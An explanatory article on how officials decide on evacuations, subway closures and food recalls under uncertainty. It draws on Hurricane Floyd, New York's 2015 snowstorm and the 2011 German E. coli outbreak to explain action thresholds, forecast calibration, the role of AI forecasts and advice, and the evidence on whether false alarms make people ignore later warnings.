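# AI advice on evacuations, closures and recalls: unequal errors, blame and accountability

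## What goes wrong when an official evacuates, closes or recalls too early or too late?

Public officials sometimes have to order people out of their homes, shut schools, beaches or railways, or take a product off sale before anyone knows whether the danger is real. Waiting brings better information, but an evacuation takes many hours to carry out, and contaminated food keeps making people ill while laboratories test it. So officials act on estimates, and some orders turn out to be unnecessary while others come too late. Artificial intelligence (AI) now supplies a growing share of those estimates, and sometimes advice on how to respond. Officials faced this problem long before AI, as a hurricane, a snowstorm and an outbreak of food poisoning show.

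### Miami, 1999

On Monday 13 September 1999, Hurricane Floyd was heading for the Bahamas and Florida with winds of 155 miles an hour. Most computer forecasts showed it turning north before it reached Miami, but Alex Penelas, the mayor of Miami-Dade County, ordered about 270,000 people to leave because "we can't risk it not turning" (*Floridians Ordered to Flee as Hurricane Floyd Nears*, Los Angeles Times).

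Hurricane Floyd turned, and on Tuesday forecasters dropped the warning for Miami, 24 hours after schools and shops had shut, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Million Are Urged to Flee Floyd*. *Preliminary Report Hurricane Floyd* (Pasch, Kimberlain and Stewart, 1999), the official record of the storm, lists a peak gust of 29 knots and 0.04 inches of rain in Miami. A protective order for a danger that does not materialise is a *false alarm*. The term applies only to Miami, because Floyd killed 57 people, 35 of them in North Carolina, mostly by freshwater flooding.

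The mayor did not necessarily make a mistake. Pasch and colleagues wrote that the warnings for south-east Florida "proved unnecessary" but that issuing them was "prudent", given the uncertainty and the time an evacuation needs. Their figures support the second judgement. While US warnings were in force, forecasts made 36 hours ahead put Floyd on average 104 nautical miles too far west. The eye passed about 95 nautical miles from Cape Canaveral, so an error of the same size in the other direction would have covered that distance.

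The management scholar Zur Shapira, in *Cost of errors of omission and errors of commission in risk management*, thinks that most rational people would have decided as the mayor did, and that some of those who suffer losses from a false alarm become very critical afterwards. Shapira places the storm 100 miles off Miami when the mayor decided. Newspaper reports from that night put it 360 miles away, which makes the mayor's position harder because the forecast was less certain.

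### New York, 2015

On Monday 26 January 2015 the US National Weather Service predicted 20 to 30 inches of snow for New York City, according to the website Weather Underground (2015). Around noon Tom Prendergast, head of the agency that runs the subway, said he did not expect to close it, because trains could still run underground. About four hours later Governor Andrew Cuomo closed the entire subway because of snow for the first time in its 110 years. The forecast had not materially changed in between, according to WNYC's *MTA Had Plan to Keep Subways Running Despite Heavy Snow* (2015).

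The storm then passed 50 to 75 miles east of its predicted track. Central Park got 9.8 inches of snow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Feared snowstorm fizzles in New York but clobbers New England* (2015). Trains were running again by about nine the next morning.

This was also a false alarm. In Miami only the storm was in doubt, but in New York it was also unclear whether closing the subway was the right response even to 30 inches of snow. The transit agency's 360-page winter plan called for reduced service in such a storm, with subway cars parked on underground express tracks. Prendergast said afterwards that running a special schedule while clearing the tracks would have been too complicated. Officials therefore need to know the probability of the harm that the order would prevent, and a snowfall forecast is only part of that.

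The plan was a response to the opposite error. In December 2010 a storm dropped 20 inches of snow on the city while the subway kept running. Some 40 trains got stuck, and hundreds of passengers spent nearly ten hours on one of them without food, water or heat. This was a *miss*, meaning that the danger materialised and the protective order came too late or not at all. A local blogger quoted by WNYC accused Cuomo of closing the system in 2015 to avoid headlines about another stranded train. Cuomo's explanation, in DW's *New York officials apologize for Juno forecast* (2015), was that "you lean toward safety".

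### Hamburg, 2011

In May 2011 an unusual strain of the bacterium *E. coli* began making people in northern Germany seriously ill. The country's public health institute, the Robert Koch Institute, eventually counted 3,842 cases in *Final presentation and evaluation of epidemiological findings in the EHEC O104:H4 Outbreak* (2011). Of these patients, 855 developed haemolytic-uraemic syndrome, a complication that can destroy the kidneys, and 53 people died.

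Early interviews with patients suggested that salad was the source. On 25 May two federal institutes advised people not to eat raw tomatoes, cucumbers or leaf lettuce. According to the chronology in *Prospective Genomic Characterization of the German Enterohemorrhagic Escherichia coli O104:H4 Outbreak*, tests a day later found a toxin-producing *E. coli* on Spanish cucumbers. The state of Hamburg told the public and the rest of the European Union, and named two Spanish companies. Further tests took days to show that the bacteria on the cucumbers were a different strain from the one causing the outbreak.

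On 5 June investigators turned to sprouts. Food Safety News explains that few patients had mentioned eating sprouts, and many had eaten them in salads with the suspected vegetables. When investigators used restaurant recipes instead of patients' memories, they found that guests who had eaten sprouts were about 14 times as likely to fall ill. They also traced all 41 well-documented clusters of cases to a single German producer.

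Hamburg's announcement was therefore a false alarm about cucumbers, and while the sprouts stayed on sale there was also a miss. A recall can fail in both ways at once when the danger is real but the target is wrong. The epidemiologist Dirk Werber (2025), in *When to take action in food-borne disease outbreaks?*, calls the announcement premature because neither the interviews nor the laboratory finding convincingly implicated cucumbers, but adds in Hamburg's defence that its population then faced a high risk of severe illness. After the false alarm, the European Union paid growers €227 million in compensation, according to The Local's *Spanish sue Hamburg for E.coli cucumber warning* (2011). The harm from the miss is harder to estimate. New illnesses had already peaked on 21 and 22 May, so naming sprouts instead of cucumbers on 26 May could have spared only people who had not yet eaten the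 sprouts.

### What an estimate can and cannot show

A *probability* is a number from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%) that expresses how likely an event is, given the available evidence, such as a 10% chance that hurricane-force winds reach Miami by Wednesday. The minimum probability that justifies an order depends on how much harm a miss would do compared with a false alarm.

The *base rate* is how often the event happens in comparable situations, before anyone looks at the particular evidence. Germany had a good base rate for the kidney complication, a median of 13 cases in the same weeks of the five previous years, so 855 could not be chance. For the cucumbers, the relevant base rate was how often they carry some harmful *E. coli* when there is no outbreak. Suppose, to use an invented number, that 2 in every 100 do. A laboratory that tests 200 cucumbers will then find about four contaminated ones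 whether or not cucumbers are the cause, so the finding is almost worthless as evidence that they are.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and what happens. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the storms given a 10% chance of striking will strike. *Discrimination* is the ability to rank dangerous cases above safe ones, even if the probabilities themselves are wrong. A forecaster who discriminates well gives higher probabilities to the storms that strike than to those that turn away.

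A forecaster can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose 100 hurricanes approach a county and 10 hit it. A forecaster who gives every storm a 10% chance of hitting is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so the forecasts can't help anyone decide which storms to flee. Another forecaster gives 90% to the ten that hit and 80% to the ninety that miss. This ranks the storms perfectly, but a mayor who took the 80% at face value would evacuate the county for all ninety misses. An official deciding whether to act on a particular storm needs both calibration and discrimination.

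A single case can't show whether an estimate was good. Hurricane Floyd could have turned away from Miami whether the chance of a strike was 5% or 40%. We can tell which estimate was better only with a long record of forecasts, and long records are scarce for rare dangers.

### Who decides, and who answers for it

In the United States, local officials make most evacuation decisions because they have the best information on the ground, a former deputy head of the federal emergency agency told CNN. These officials are usually mayors, county managers or emergency directors, but the arrangement varies. When Hurricane Isaias approached Alabama in October 2026, Governor Kay Ivey ordered visitors off the coast at the request of local officials, according to *Ivey Orders Mandatory Coastal Evacuation as Hurricane Isaias Nears Alabama* (2026). In New York in 2015, the mayor learned of the subway closure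 as the governor was announcing it. A school head or district superintendent typically decides whether to close a school.

With food, the decision is split further. During Germany's 2011 *E. coli* outbreak, federal institutes gave the general advice and a state government named the companies. EU rules also required Germany to report suspected contamination to a shared alert system, according to DW's *E. coli on the mind* (2011). Werber notes that no guidance exists on how strong the evidence must be before an authority acts, and that practice differs between countries.

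Officials generally rely on somebody else's estimate. Penelas spoke by telephone with the head of the National Hurricane Center, and Cuomo relied on the National Weather Service. Mayors have to decide whether to evacuate a city using forecasts they cannot check, made by people who do not have to make that decision.

After an error, an official may face *blame*, which covers criticism, career damage and legal trouble, and can come whatever a court would find. *Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision to a body that can judge it and impose consequences, and it can clear an official as well as condemn one. The blogger's attack on Cuomo was blame, since nobody had to hear the governor's reasons first. The German outbreak led to accountability in court. Vegetable growers sued over the federal advice on raw salad, and a Berlin court dismissed their claims, partly because the institutes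 had been open about what they did not know and why. The growers withdrew their appeals after the higher court signalled that it agreed, according to the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), one of the institutes they had sued. But a judge decided that Hamburg owed the two Spanish firms compensation for the extra damage caused by naming them, according to *Germany to pay compensation for 2011 EHEC crisis* on the trade site HortiDaily.

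### What AI systems hand the official

AI enters this chain in several forms, and they differ in what lands on the official's desk.

Specialised forecasting models produce probabilities. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes one trained on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms. For each cyclone, it generates 1,000 possible futures up to 15 days ahead and uses them to map the chance of dangerous winds. If hurricane-force winds reach a town in 120 of those futures, the map shows 12% there. Generating more futures makes rare dangers less likely to be missed. A year earlier, the system produced 50 at a time, and a danger with a 1% chance would be absent from all 50 about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). Among 1,000, it should appear about ten times.

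A mayor rarely gets this output directly. At the National Hurricane Center, human forecasters use AI models as guidance and write the official forecast themselves, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. Looking back on the 2025 season, Hogsett rated the official forecast above any single model. By September 2026, DeepMind's model was beating the official track forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, according to the Miami station Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

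A risk score is a number or band, such as 7 out of 10 or "high", that a statistical model computes from recorded facts about a case. American courts use such scores in bail decisions to rank defendants by the chance that they will miss a hearing or be arrested again, and hospitals use them to sort patients by urgency. A food agency could rank factories for inspection in the same way. These scores are cruder than calibrated probabilities. A 7 out of 10 does not mean a 70% chance, and may mean only that the case ranks above the 6s. Much of the research on how people respond to algorithmic advice comes from courts and hospitals. Applying it to evacuations needs care, because a judge sees hundreds of similar defendants, while a mayor may order one evacuation in a term, for a quarter of a million people.

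Officials already use language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants, often without permission. In October 2026 a county emergency manager in Alabama asked a chatbot for a graphic of where Isaias might bring a jet of high winds, and published the result, which was meteorologically wrong. Bittle (2026) reports in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* that most emergency agencies do not permit such use and that experts think it is pervasive anyway.

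A language model may give its advice as a category, without a probability. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) tested a weather assistant that returns a main concern, one of five severity levels from "none" to "extreme", and a list of steps to take. When the underlying model was not given official alerts, 26 of its 69 answers during real alerts described calm or no immediate threat. When it was given the alerts, none did. But the alerts alone did not stop it from overreacting. In 32 cases with no alert in force, it reported some level of severity in 28 under a neutral prompt and in none under the developer's own prompt, which included an instruction not to invent urgency, though the weather data were the same. This was a small pilot, with one model and five days of alerts, none of them of the highest severity, and the person who judged the answers had also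 built the system.

A language model can also give a *recommendation*, advice that names an action. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses test prompts that ask for one of two words, ACT or HOLD, and state the costs of a false alarm and a miss, for instance 20 and 80. Some versions leave out one or both costs, and the correct response is then to identify what is missing. Costs are also missing when an official asks a chatbot whether to evacuate without mentioning them. The accuracy of a forecast, such as a 12% chance of hurricane-force winds, doesn't depend on what an evacuation costs, but whether "evacuate" is the right advice does. A chatbot's answer of "evacuate" therefore rests on some assumption about the costs, even if the official never sees it.

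## How likely must the danger be before acting is worth it?

Since at least 1922, meteorologists have had a formula for weighing the probability of a danger against the costs of acting and of not acting, according to *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

### The action threshold

Suppose a mayor has to decide now whether to order an evacuation, and the hurricane will strike with probability p. Ordering is a mistake only if the hurricane stays away, which happens with probability 1 − p, and the mistake then costs c_FA, the cost of a false alarm. Over many storms with the same p, the mistakes from ordering cost (1 − p) × c_FA per storm on average. Not ordering is a mistake only if the hurricane strikes, so those mistakes cost p × c_M on average, where c_M is the cost of a miss. Ordering is at least as good as not ordering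 when

(1 − p) × c_FA ≤ p × c_M

Adding p × c_FA to both sides gives c_FA ≤ p × (c_FA + c_M), and therefore

p ≥ c_FA / (c_FA + c_M)

The right-hand side is the *action threshold*, the probability above which acting is better on average than waiting. It depends only on the *cost ratio*, c_M divided by c_FA. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 10%, and at 99 times it falls to 1%.

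Weather economists usually write the rule as "act when p exceeds C/L", where p is the probability of the danger, C is the cost of acting and L is the loss that acting would avert. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, derive it from Aesop's fable. If the boy cries wolf, the villagers lose C in working time whether or not there is a wolf. If he keeps quiet, they lose sheep worth L with probability p, or pL on average. He should cry wolf when pL is greater than C. Roulston and Smith put C at $60 (six villagers for an hour at $10 each) and L at $600 (three sheep), so he should cry wolf when the chance of a wolf is above 10%.

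The two formulas are equivalent. A false alarm costs C more than doing nothing, so c_FA = C. A miss costs L, but acting in time would still have cost C, so the error itself costs only the difference, c_M = L − C. The two add up to L, so c_FA / (c_FA + c_M) equals C/L. The cost ratio in the fable, which is 9, is easy to confuse with the "cost–loss ratio" C/L, which is 0.1.

### A county that should act at 10%

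Take an invented county where an evacuation costs $2 million and, if the hurricane strikes, averts $20 million in losses.

| | Hurricane strikes | Hurricane stays away |
|---|---|---|
| County evacuates | $2 million | $2 million |
| County does not evacuate | $20 million | 0 |

Here c_FA is 2, c_M is 18 and the threshold is 2/20, or 10%. At a 12% chance of a strike, staying put costs $2.4 million on average, so the county should spend the $2 million and evacuate. At 6%, staying put costs $1.2 million on average, so it should not evacuate. Real evacuations can cost far more. Taylor (2007), in a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, puts a full evacuation of the Marine Corps bases in eastern North Carolina at $30 million to $50 million. The threshold is still 10% if both the cost and the averted loss are twenty times as large.

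A county that follows this rule will order many evacuations that turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose it faces twenty storms over several decades, each with a 12% chance of striking. Evacuating every time would cost $40 million, and about 17 or 18 of the evacuations would be false alarms. Never evacuating would cost $48 million on average, so evacuating every time would save an average of $8 million.

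Roulston and Smith calculate that a 10% threshold can produce up to 90% false alarms if nearly all the warnings come just above it. The share is lower if some storms have higher forecast probabilities. If every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common, it is 45%. So nobody can tell from a count of false alarms alone whether an official's threshold is too low.

These averages describe outcomes across many counties, or in one county under many mayors, so a mayor who orders one evacuation in a career will never see them. A mayor who thinks a disaster is worse than its dollar total suggests can raise c_M, which lowers the threshold.

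### When a wrong probability matters

Suppose the true chance of a strike is 12% but the forecast is 6%. The county stays put and loses $2.4 million on average, when evacuating would have cost $2 million, so the forecast error costs $0.4 million on average. The opposite error, forecasting 12% when the true chance is 6%, leads to a needless evacuation and costs $0.8 million on average. Forecasting 56% when the true chance is 62% is just as large an error in percentage points but costs nothing, because the county evacuates either way.

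The best forecast overall may not be the best for a particular decision. *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared an AI weather model, ArchesWeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based forecasts for 2021. One test was the decision whether to start protecting people from heat. The two systems did about equally well on standard measures of accuracy. On how well each predicted the cost of decisions based on it, the AI model often did better for very high temperatures, but the ranking changed with the temperature, the costs and the region. The study shows that an official can't choose a model from an overall accuracy score without knowing the threshold. It doesn't show which model an emergency manager should use, because its cost figures were invented and it covered only one year.

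PreventionWeb's *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* reports a similar result for ECMWF's own AI model. The physics-based model catches more of the dangerous events in some southern European cities, so it suits cases where protection is cheap compared with the loss. The AI model raises fewer false alarms, so it suits cases where protection is expensive.

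A low threshold also makes it more important to have a probability instead of a single prediction. A forecast has economic value for a user if following it costs less than both always acting and never acting. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single AI forecast of unusually extreme weather one day ahead had value only for users with a C/L between about 0.06 and 0.56. An *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that gives users a probability, had value from 0.01 to 0.89. The invented county, at 0.10, could use either. A county with a threshold of 3% would gain nothing from the single forecast, which gives only a yes or a no, and often a no when the chance is 3% or 5%. Below 1%, even probabilities may not help much. In *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026), the models struggled to provide value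 for rain and wind at thresholds that low.

### Late, incomplete and partial evacuations

The C/L rule assumes that acting averts the whole loss. *Roads or Radar* (Kim and Bickel, 2008) instead lets the loss grow the later an evacuation starts, because fewer people get out in time. L then becomes the loss that acting now would still avert. If the county orders its evacuation so late that only half the people at risk can leave, the order still costs $2 million but averts $10 million, and the threshold rises to 20%. An official deciding late may therefore need a higher probability to justify an order. If hardly anyone can get out, even a certain strike may not justify putting people on the roads.

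Residents who ignore the order also raise the threshold, unless the cost falls in proportion to the averted loss. If half the residents stay at home and both the cost and the averted loss halve, the threshold remains 10%. If the averted loss halves but the cost stays at $2 million because shops and schools close anyway, the threshold rises to 20%.

Roulston and Smith also consider residents who comply less because they have seen too many false alarms. In their simplest version, all forecast probabilities are equally common and the share of people who comply equals the warning threshold, so a 30% threshold gets 30% compliance. When protection is very cheap compared with the loss, the best threshold is then about 58%. But Roulston and Smith assumed this relation between false alarms and compliance rather than measuring it, and Wiens, Mahdavian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Evacuation-Decisions*,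 describe the effect found in actual studies as rather modest. Roulston and Smith's results also show that raising the threshold saves less than 5% when high-probability forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms.

Officials can also evacuate only part of an area. Domestic Preparedness, a trade publication for emergency managers, warns against treating full evacuation and staying at home as the only choices. Suppose the invented county has two parts. Evacuating the coast costs $0.5 million and averts $12 million in losses, while evacuating the inland area costs $1.5 million and averts $8 million. The threshold is then about 4% for the coast and about 19% for the inland area. At a 12% chance of a strike, doing nothing costs $2.4 million on average and evacuating everyone costs $2 million. Evacuating only the coast costs $1.46 million on average, which is $0.5 million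 for the order plus $0.96 million in expected inland losses. The simple rule recommends full evacuation because it compares that option only with doing nothing.

Wiens and colleagues modelled this choice for a seaside town with a danger zone on the coast and a safer zone behind it. After a warning, the government updates the probabilities of a severe flood (coast only) and an extreme flood (the whole town), then looks for the cheapest response. It should do nothing below one threshold, evacuate the coast above it, and evacuate everyone above a second, higher threshold. Traffic widens the gap between the two thresholds, because people leaving from inland fill the roads and reduce the chance that those on the coast, who are in most danger, escape.

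The p in the rule has to be the probability of the harm that the measure would prevent. For Hamburg's cucumber warning, that was the chance that cucumbers were the source, not the chance of an outbreak, which was already certain.

### Waiting for a better forecast

The largest gap in the simple rule is that it assumes officials must act now or not at all, when they can usually wait for another forecast. Hurricane forecasts get much better as the storm approaches. In 2007 the National Hurricane Center drew circles that had a two-thirds chance of containing the storm's centre. Their radius was 179 nautical miles at 72 hours ahead, 99 at 36 hours and 39 at 12 hours, according to Kim and Bickel's paper.

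Suppose the county has a 12% forecast today, and by tonight the chance of a strike will be either 40% or zero. For today's forecast to be right, there must be a 30% chance that it rises to 40%. If evacuating tonight would cost the same and work as well, the county should wait, because it would then spend $0.6 million on average (a 30% chance of spending $2 million) instead of $2 million by evacuating now.

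But an evacuation tonight would be rushed. Suppose it costs $3 million and averts only half of the $20 million loss. If the chance rises to 40%, evacuating tonight costs $3 million plus an average remaining loss of $4 million. That $7 million total is still less than the $8 million average loss from doing nothing. The chance rises to 40% three times in ten, so waiting costs $2.1 million on average, and the county should evacuate today. This version has the same storm forecast as the earlier one and differs only in the cost of being late.

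*Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) gives the general formula for a decision that can wait for one more forecast. Let p′ be the chance that the next forecast will be bad enough to make the official act, C₁ the cost of acting then, and p̂ the chance of danger if the next forecast is not bad enough. Waiting costs p′ × C₁ + (1 − p′) × p̂ × L on average, and the official should act now if acting now costs less than that. In the version with no rush, p′ is 0.3, C₁ is $2 million and p̂ is zero, which gives the $0.6 million. On real temperature forecasts, the method led to better decisions overall than three simpler strategies, although for some costs the best of those strategies did better.

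A standard forecast does not give a mayor p′. It gives the chance of a strike but not how far that chance is likely to move by tomorrow. Regnier and Harr, in *Information Forecasting for Hurricane Preparation*, propose that forecasters publish this as well. They illustrate why with two cities, each facing a 30% chance of hurricane-force winds from a Category 3 hurricane 36 hours away. In their model, forecasts over the next 12 hours will hardly improve for Miami but will improve a great deal for Norfolk, Virginia. An official might then reasonably evacuate Miami at once but wait in Norfolk, with a faster evacuation planned in case it is needed. With the invented county's costs, waiting could still be right even though a 30% chance is three times the threshold.

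Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, compared officials who plan for future forecasts with officials who apply the simple rule afresh to each new forecast. In examples for Norfolk and for Galveston, Texas, planning ahead saved up to 8%. This suggests that the simple rule is a decent approximation, at least with the costs assumed in the paper.

The time needed to clear an area limits how long officials can wait before ordering an evacuation. Craig Fugate, a former head of the US federal emergency agency, said in an interview carried by Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2023) that emergency managers calculate a *clearance time*, which runs from the decision until the last car is safe. Some small towns need less than 12 hours, and the Florida Keys could need two days. The Conversation's *The science, skill and luck behind evacuation order calls* gives worst-case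 clearance times in South Carolina of 29 hours around Myrtle Beach and 35 hours around Charleston. An official in Charleston who wants everyone out before a major hurricane may have to decide while the forecast track is still uncertain by about a hundred miles.

Regnier (2008), in *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, calculated false alarm rates using a model of storm movement based on historical tracks. With typical clearance times, officials who want at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane that strikes must accept that at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms. In some places the figure is over 90%. The 10% is the share of striking hurricanes that officials are prepared to miss, not the probability of a strike at which they should act. To keep that share so small, they may have to evacuate when the probability of a strike is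 very low.

At the invented county's costs, that policy makes sense only if enough evacuations are followed by a hurricane. If 76 of 100 evacuations are false alarms, the county spends $200 million and averts $480 million in losses from the 24 strikes, which is far better than never evacuating. In a place where 92 are false alarms, the same spending would avert only $160 million. An official there who insisted on catching nine hurricanes out of ten would be treating a miss as worse than the county's own figures imply.

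Regnier also estimated that cutting the lead time for a decision from 72 to 48 hours could save an average of hundreds of millions of dollars a year in major population centres. In their earlier conference paper, Regnier and Harr found little benefit from shortening lead times already above about 40 hours. But they described their storm model as having very low skill, and later evidence from actual forecasts favours the larger benefit. *What Is Six Hours Worth?* (Regnier, 2020), which used the National Hurricane Center's forecasts for 2014 to 2018, found that in some regions where officials decide 48 to 72 hours ahead, each six-hour cut in lead time can reduce the false alarm rate by more than 10%.

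Faster evacuation and better forecasts can therefore partly substitute for each other, and Kim and Bickel argue that governments should probably invest in both. Molina and Rudik (2023) estimate that improvements in US hurricane forecasts since 2007 have reduced the total cost of each hurricane by 18%, or billions of dollars.

A school can close with an evening's notice, so its head can usually wait for a later forecast than a mayor who has to evacuate a city. A recall has no single deadline, because contaminated food makes more people ill each day it stays on sale. An official who waits for a laboratory result has to weigh what the result might change against the illnesses that will happen in the meantime.

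### Can anyone put a price on the errors?

The costs in these formulas include deaths. An evacuation protects people but saves little property, so the invented county's $20 million might represent four deaths averted at $5 million each. Wiens and colleagues use a similar figure, €5 million, as the *value of a statistical life*, an estimate of what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay €50 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay €5 million to prevent one death on average. The figure does not measure what a particular person's life is worth.

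Deaths caused by an evacuation also count against ordering it. Wiens and colleagues quote an estimate that 107 of the 120 deaths attributed to Hurricane Rita in 2005 happened in the heat and traffic jams of the Houston evacuation. If evacuating the county caused an average of one death every five times, that would add $1 million to the cost of each order and raise the probability of danger needed to justify it from 10% to 15%.

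These numbers are value judgements, and the threshold depends on them. Valuing each of the four lives at $10 million lowers it to 5%, and valuing them at $2.5 million raises it to 20%. Improving the weather model can't determine which value is right. An official who fears blame for a miss more than blame for a false alarm may, in effect, use a lower threshold than the public's costs justify. Who should choose the figures is a separate question.

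A mayor's evacuation decisions imply a ratio between the harm of deaths and the harm of lost wages and hotel bills. Many people object that nobody can compare the two and that a mayor should refuse to try, but a mayor who refuses still has to decide whether to evacuate. A mayor who evacuates when the chance of disaster is 12% but not when it is 8% is acting as if a miss were between about 7 and 12 times as bad as a false alarm. The mayor could avoid setting a limit on what a life is worth only by evacuating whenever there was any chance that doing so would save one.

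In their seaside-town model, Wiens and colleagues treat a flood of the whole town as a once-in-500-years event, so its probability is only about 0.07% even after the most serious warning. At that probability, a government that counts disruption and lost business as well as deaths would not evacuate the town's safer zone, while one that counts only deaths and injuries from the flood would order everybody out. Residents of that zone would stay, because even with complete trust in the government they would leave only if the probability were above about 0.11%.

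The ratio can also be set without money. A mayor who finds it offensive to put a dollar value on a life can instead decide how many needless evacuations are worth accepting to avoid one miss. If the answer is nine, the threshold is the same 10%.

This reply is strong against the claim that an official can avoid weighing the errors, but it does not show that the implied ratio is a good one, or even that the official believes in it. Roulston and Smith note that the UK's Met Office issued early warnings of severe weather at a probability of 60%. Under the simple rule, this implies that missing a severe storm is only two-thirds as bad as a false alarm, which is hard to believe. They suggest that such a high threshold may make sense if people ignore frequent warnings. An official may also be waiting for a better forecast, or may decide inconsistently and have no single ratio. The formula also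 adds up costs without regard to who bears them, so it treats an evacuation that costs everyone a day's pay like one that ruins a few businesses, if the totals are equal. This is a reasonable objection to the formula, and estimating the costs more accurately would not answer it.

Officials often don't need an exact value for a life. If reasonable people set the county's threshold anywhere between 5% and 20%, they would all agree that a 30% chance of a strike justifies an evacuation and that a 2% chance does not. Their disagreement about the value of a life affects the decision only when the forecast is between 5% and 20%.

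## What do errors cost the public, and what do they cost the official?

The $2 million cost of a false alarm in the invented county covers only one storm. People who left for nothing may also stay home next time, which researchers call the *cry wolf effect*. If they do, the false alarm makes the next evacuation less effective, and the threshold should be higher than 10%.

Warning fatigue is a popular explanation after disasters. Floods in Texas killed at least 133 people in July 2025, and some local authorities and camps delayed evacuating despite clear alerts, according to EHN's *Early flood and fire warnings often go unheeded* (2025). A Gizmodo article on the floods gives warning fatigue as a main reason people think a flood can't be that bad. But nobody can tell from one disaster how many more people would have left if earlier warnings had been more accurate. Researchers have therefore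 looked for the effect in casualty records, surveys and experiments.

### Do people ignore warnings after false alarms?

Much of this research concerns tornado warnings in the United States, which tell people to take shelter at once. The *false alarm ratio*, the share of warnings with no tornado, is about three in four and varies from place to place.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm ratios, other things being equal. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. This would be a large effect if the false alarms caused it, but casualty records don't show how people responded to warnings, and areas with many false alarms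 may differ in other ways that the model missed.

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports a telephone survey of 804 people in 17 counties, conducted between 2008 and 2010. Interviewers called within about a month of a tornado or a tornado warning in the county and asked people what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have done something to protect themselves. The results imply that if half the residents of one county protect themselves, only about 45% would do so in a similar county where the ratio is 10 percentage points higher. The effect on taking shelter was larger.

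Residents did not seem to know how common false alarms were. About 65% rated their frequency 1 or 2 on a scale of 1 to 10, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most areas. These ratings did not predict whether residents acted. So if false alarms changed their behaviour, it was not because of how common they thought the alarms were. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result, and their response rate was only 11%.

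Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect. They surveyed 4,162 residents of twelve southeastern states online in 2016 and matched the answers to five years of warnings in each resident's county. The county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people had acted on an earlier tornado alert. As in the telephone survey, people underestimated the ratio, putting it at 39% on average when it was about 87%.

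People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have taken action. Lim and colleagues call this counterintuitive and cite a 2017 survey of students in Nebraska that found the reverse. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely both notice more false alarms and take warnings more seriously, but they did not test this explanation. About 58% of respondents said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess them. These answers are predictions, so they are weaker evidence than reports of what people did.

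*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment that varied the rate of false alarms while keeping everything else the same. Participants decided whether to salt a town's roads on a series of simulated winter nights, using a temperature forecast and advice from a computer. Salting cost $1,000 and an icy night without salt cost $5,000, so salting was worth it on average when the chance of freezing was above 20%. Depending on the group, the computer advised salting once that chance reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. The share of its advice to salt that turned out to be a false alarm ranged from 68% to 53%.

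Participants made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high or very low. With the 10% threshold, the computer advised salting on nights when it wasn't worth the money, and with the 40% threshold it advised against salting on nights when it was. Lowering the false alarm rate from 64% to 60% did not significantly change how often people followed the advice or how well they decided. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice helped more than removing some of the false alarms.

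### Why the studies disagree

The studies measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, Trainor and colleagues asked about a warning a few weeks old, and Lim and colleagues asked about an event that could have happened much longer ago. LeClerc and Joslyn's participants stood to lose play money and found out every night whether the advice had been right.

An effect was also harder to detect in the southeastern counties. About 30% of the people in Lim and colleagues' survey lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been a false alarm. The average county had only about 13 warnings in that time, so one tornado more or fewer could change its false-alarm ratio by several points, and such noise tends to hide a real effect.

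This probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In the example where 50% of residents act, the margins of error in the 2019 paper imply that a false alarm ratio 10 points higher would reduce that share to no lower than about 48%, compared with 45% in the earlier survey. Something else may have changed between the two studies, such as the introduction of emergency alerts on mobile phones in 2012, or the higher figure may have come partly from an unrepresentative sample. False alarms probably reduce the response to tornado warnings in some places, but nobody has established by how much.

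Trainor and colleagues' review of earlier research found no cry wolf effect for hurricanes. Hurricane evacuations are much rarer than tornado warnings, so people have fewer false alarms to remember, but each one takes up days of their time instead of minutes. In the briefing note *False Alarms and Near Misses*, Brenda Mackie writes that people who understand why a single false alarm happened will usually respond just as well to the next warning, but that the response weakens over time for hazards with many false alarms.

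The town of Carnation, in Washington State, lies below a dam, and the siren that warns of a dam failure went off by mistake eight times between 2020 and 2024, according to the magazine Nautilus. The first time, residents packed their cars and sat in a traffic jam. Later the mayor drove up to the evacuation site each time the alarm sounded and found that "nobody's coming up". One resident said she would now wait to find out whether the danger was real, but the director of a centre for elderly people said the alarms had left it better prepared. The mistakes were hard to excuse because, unlike an evacuation order, the faulty siren had no evidence of danger behind it, so Carnation probably shows the effect of false alarms at its worst.

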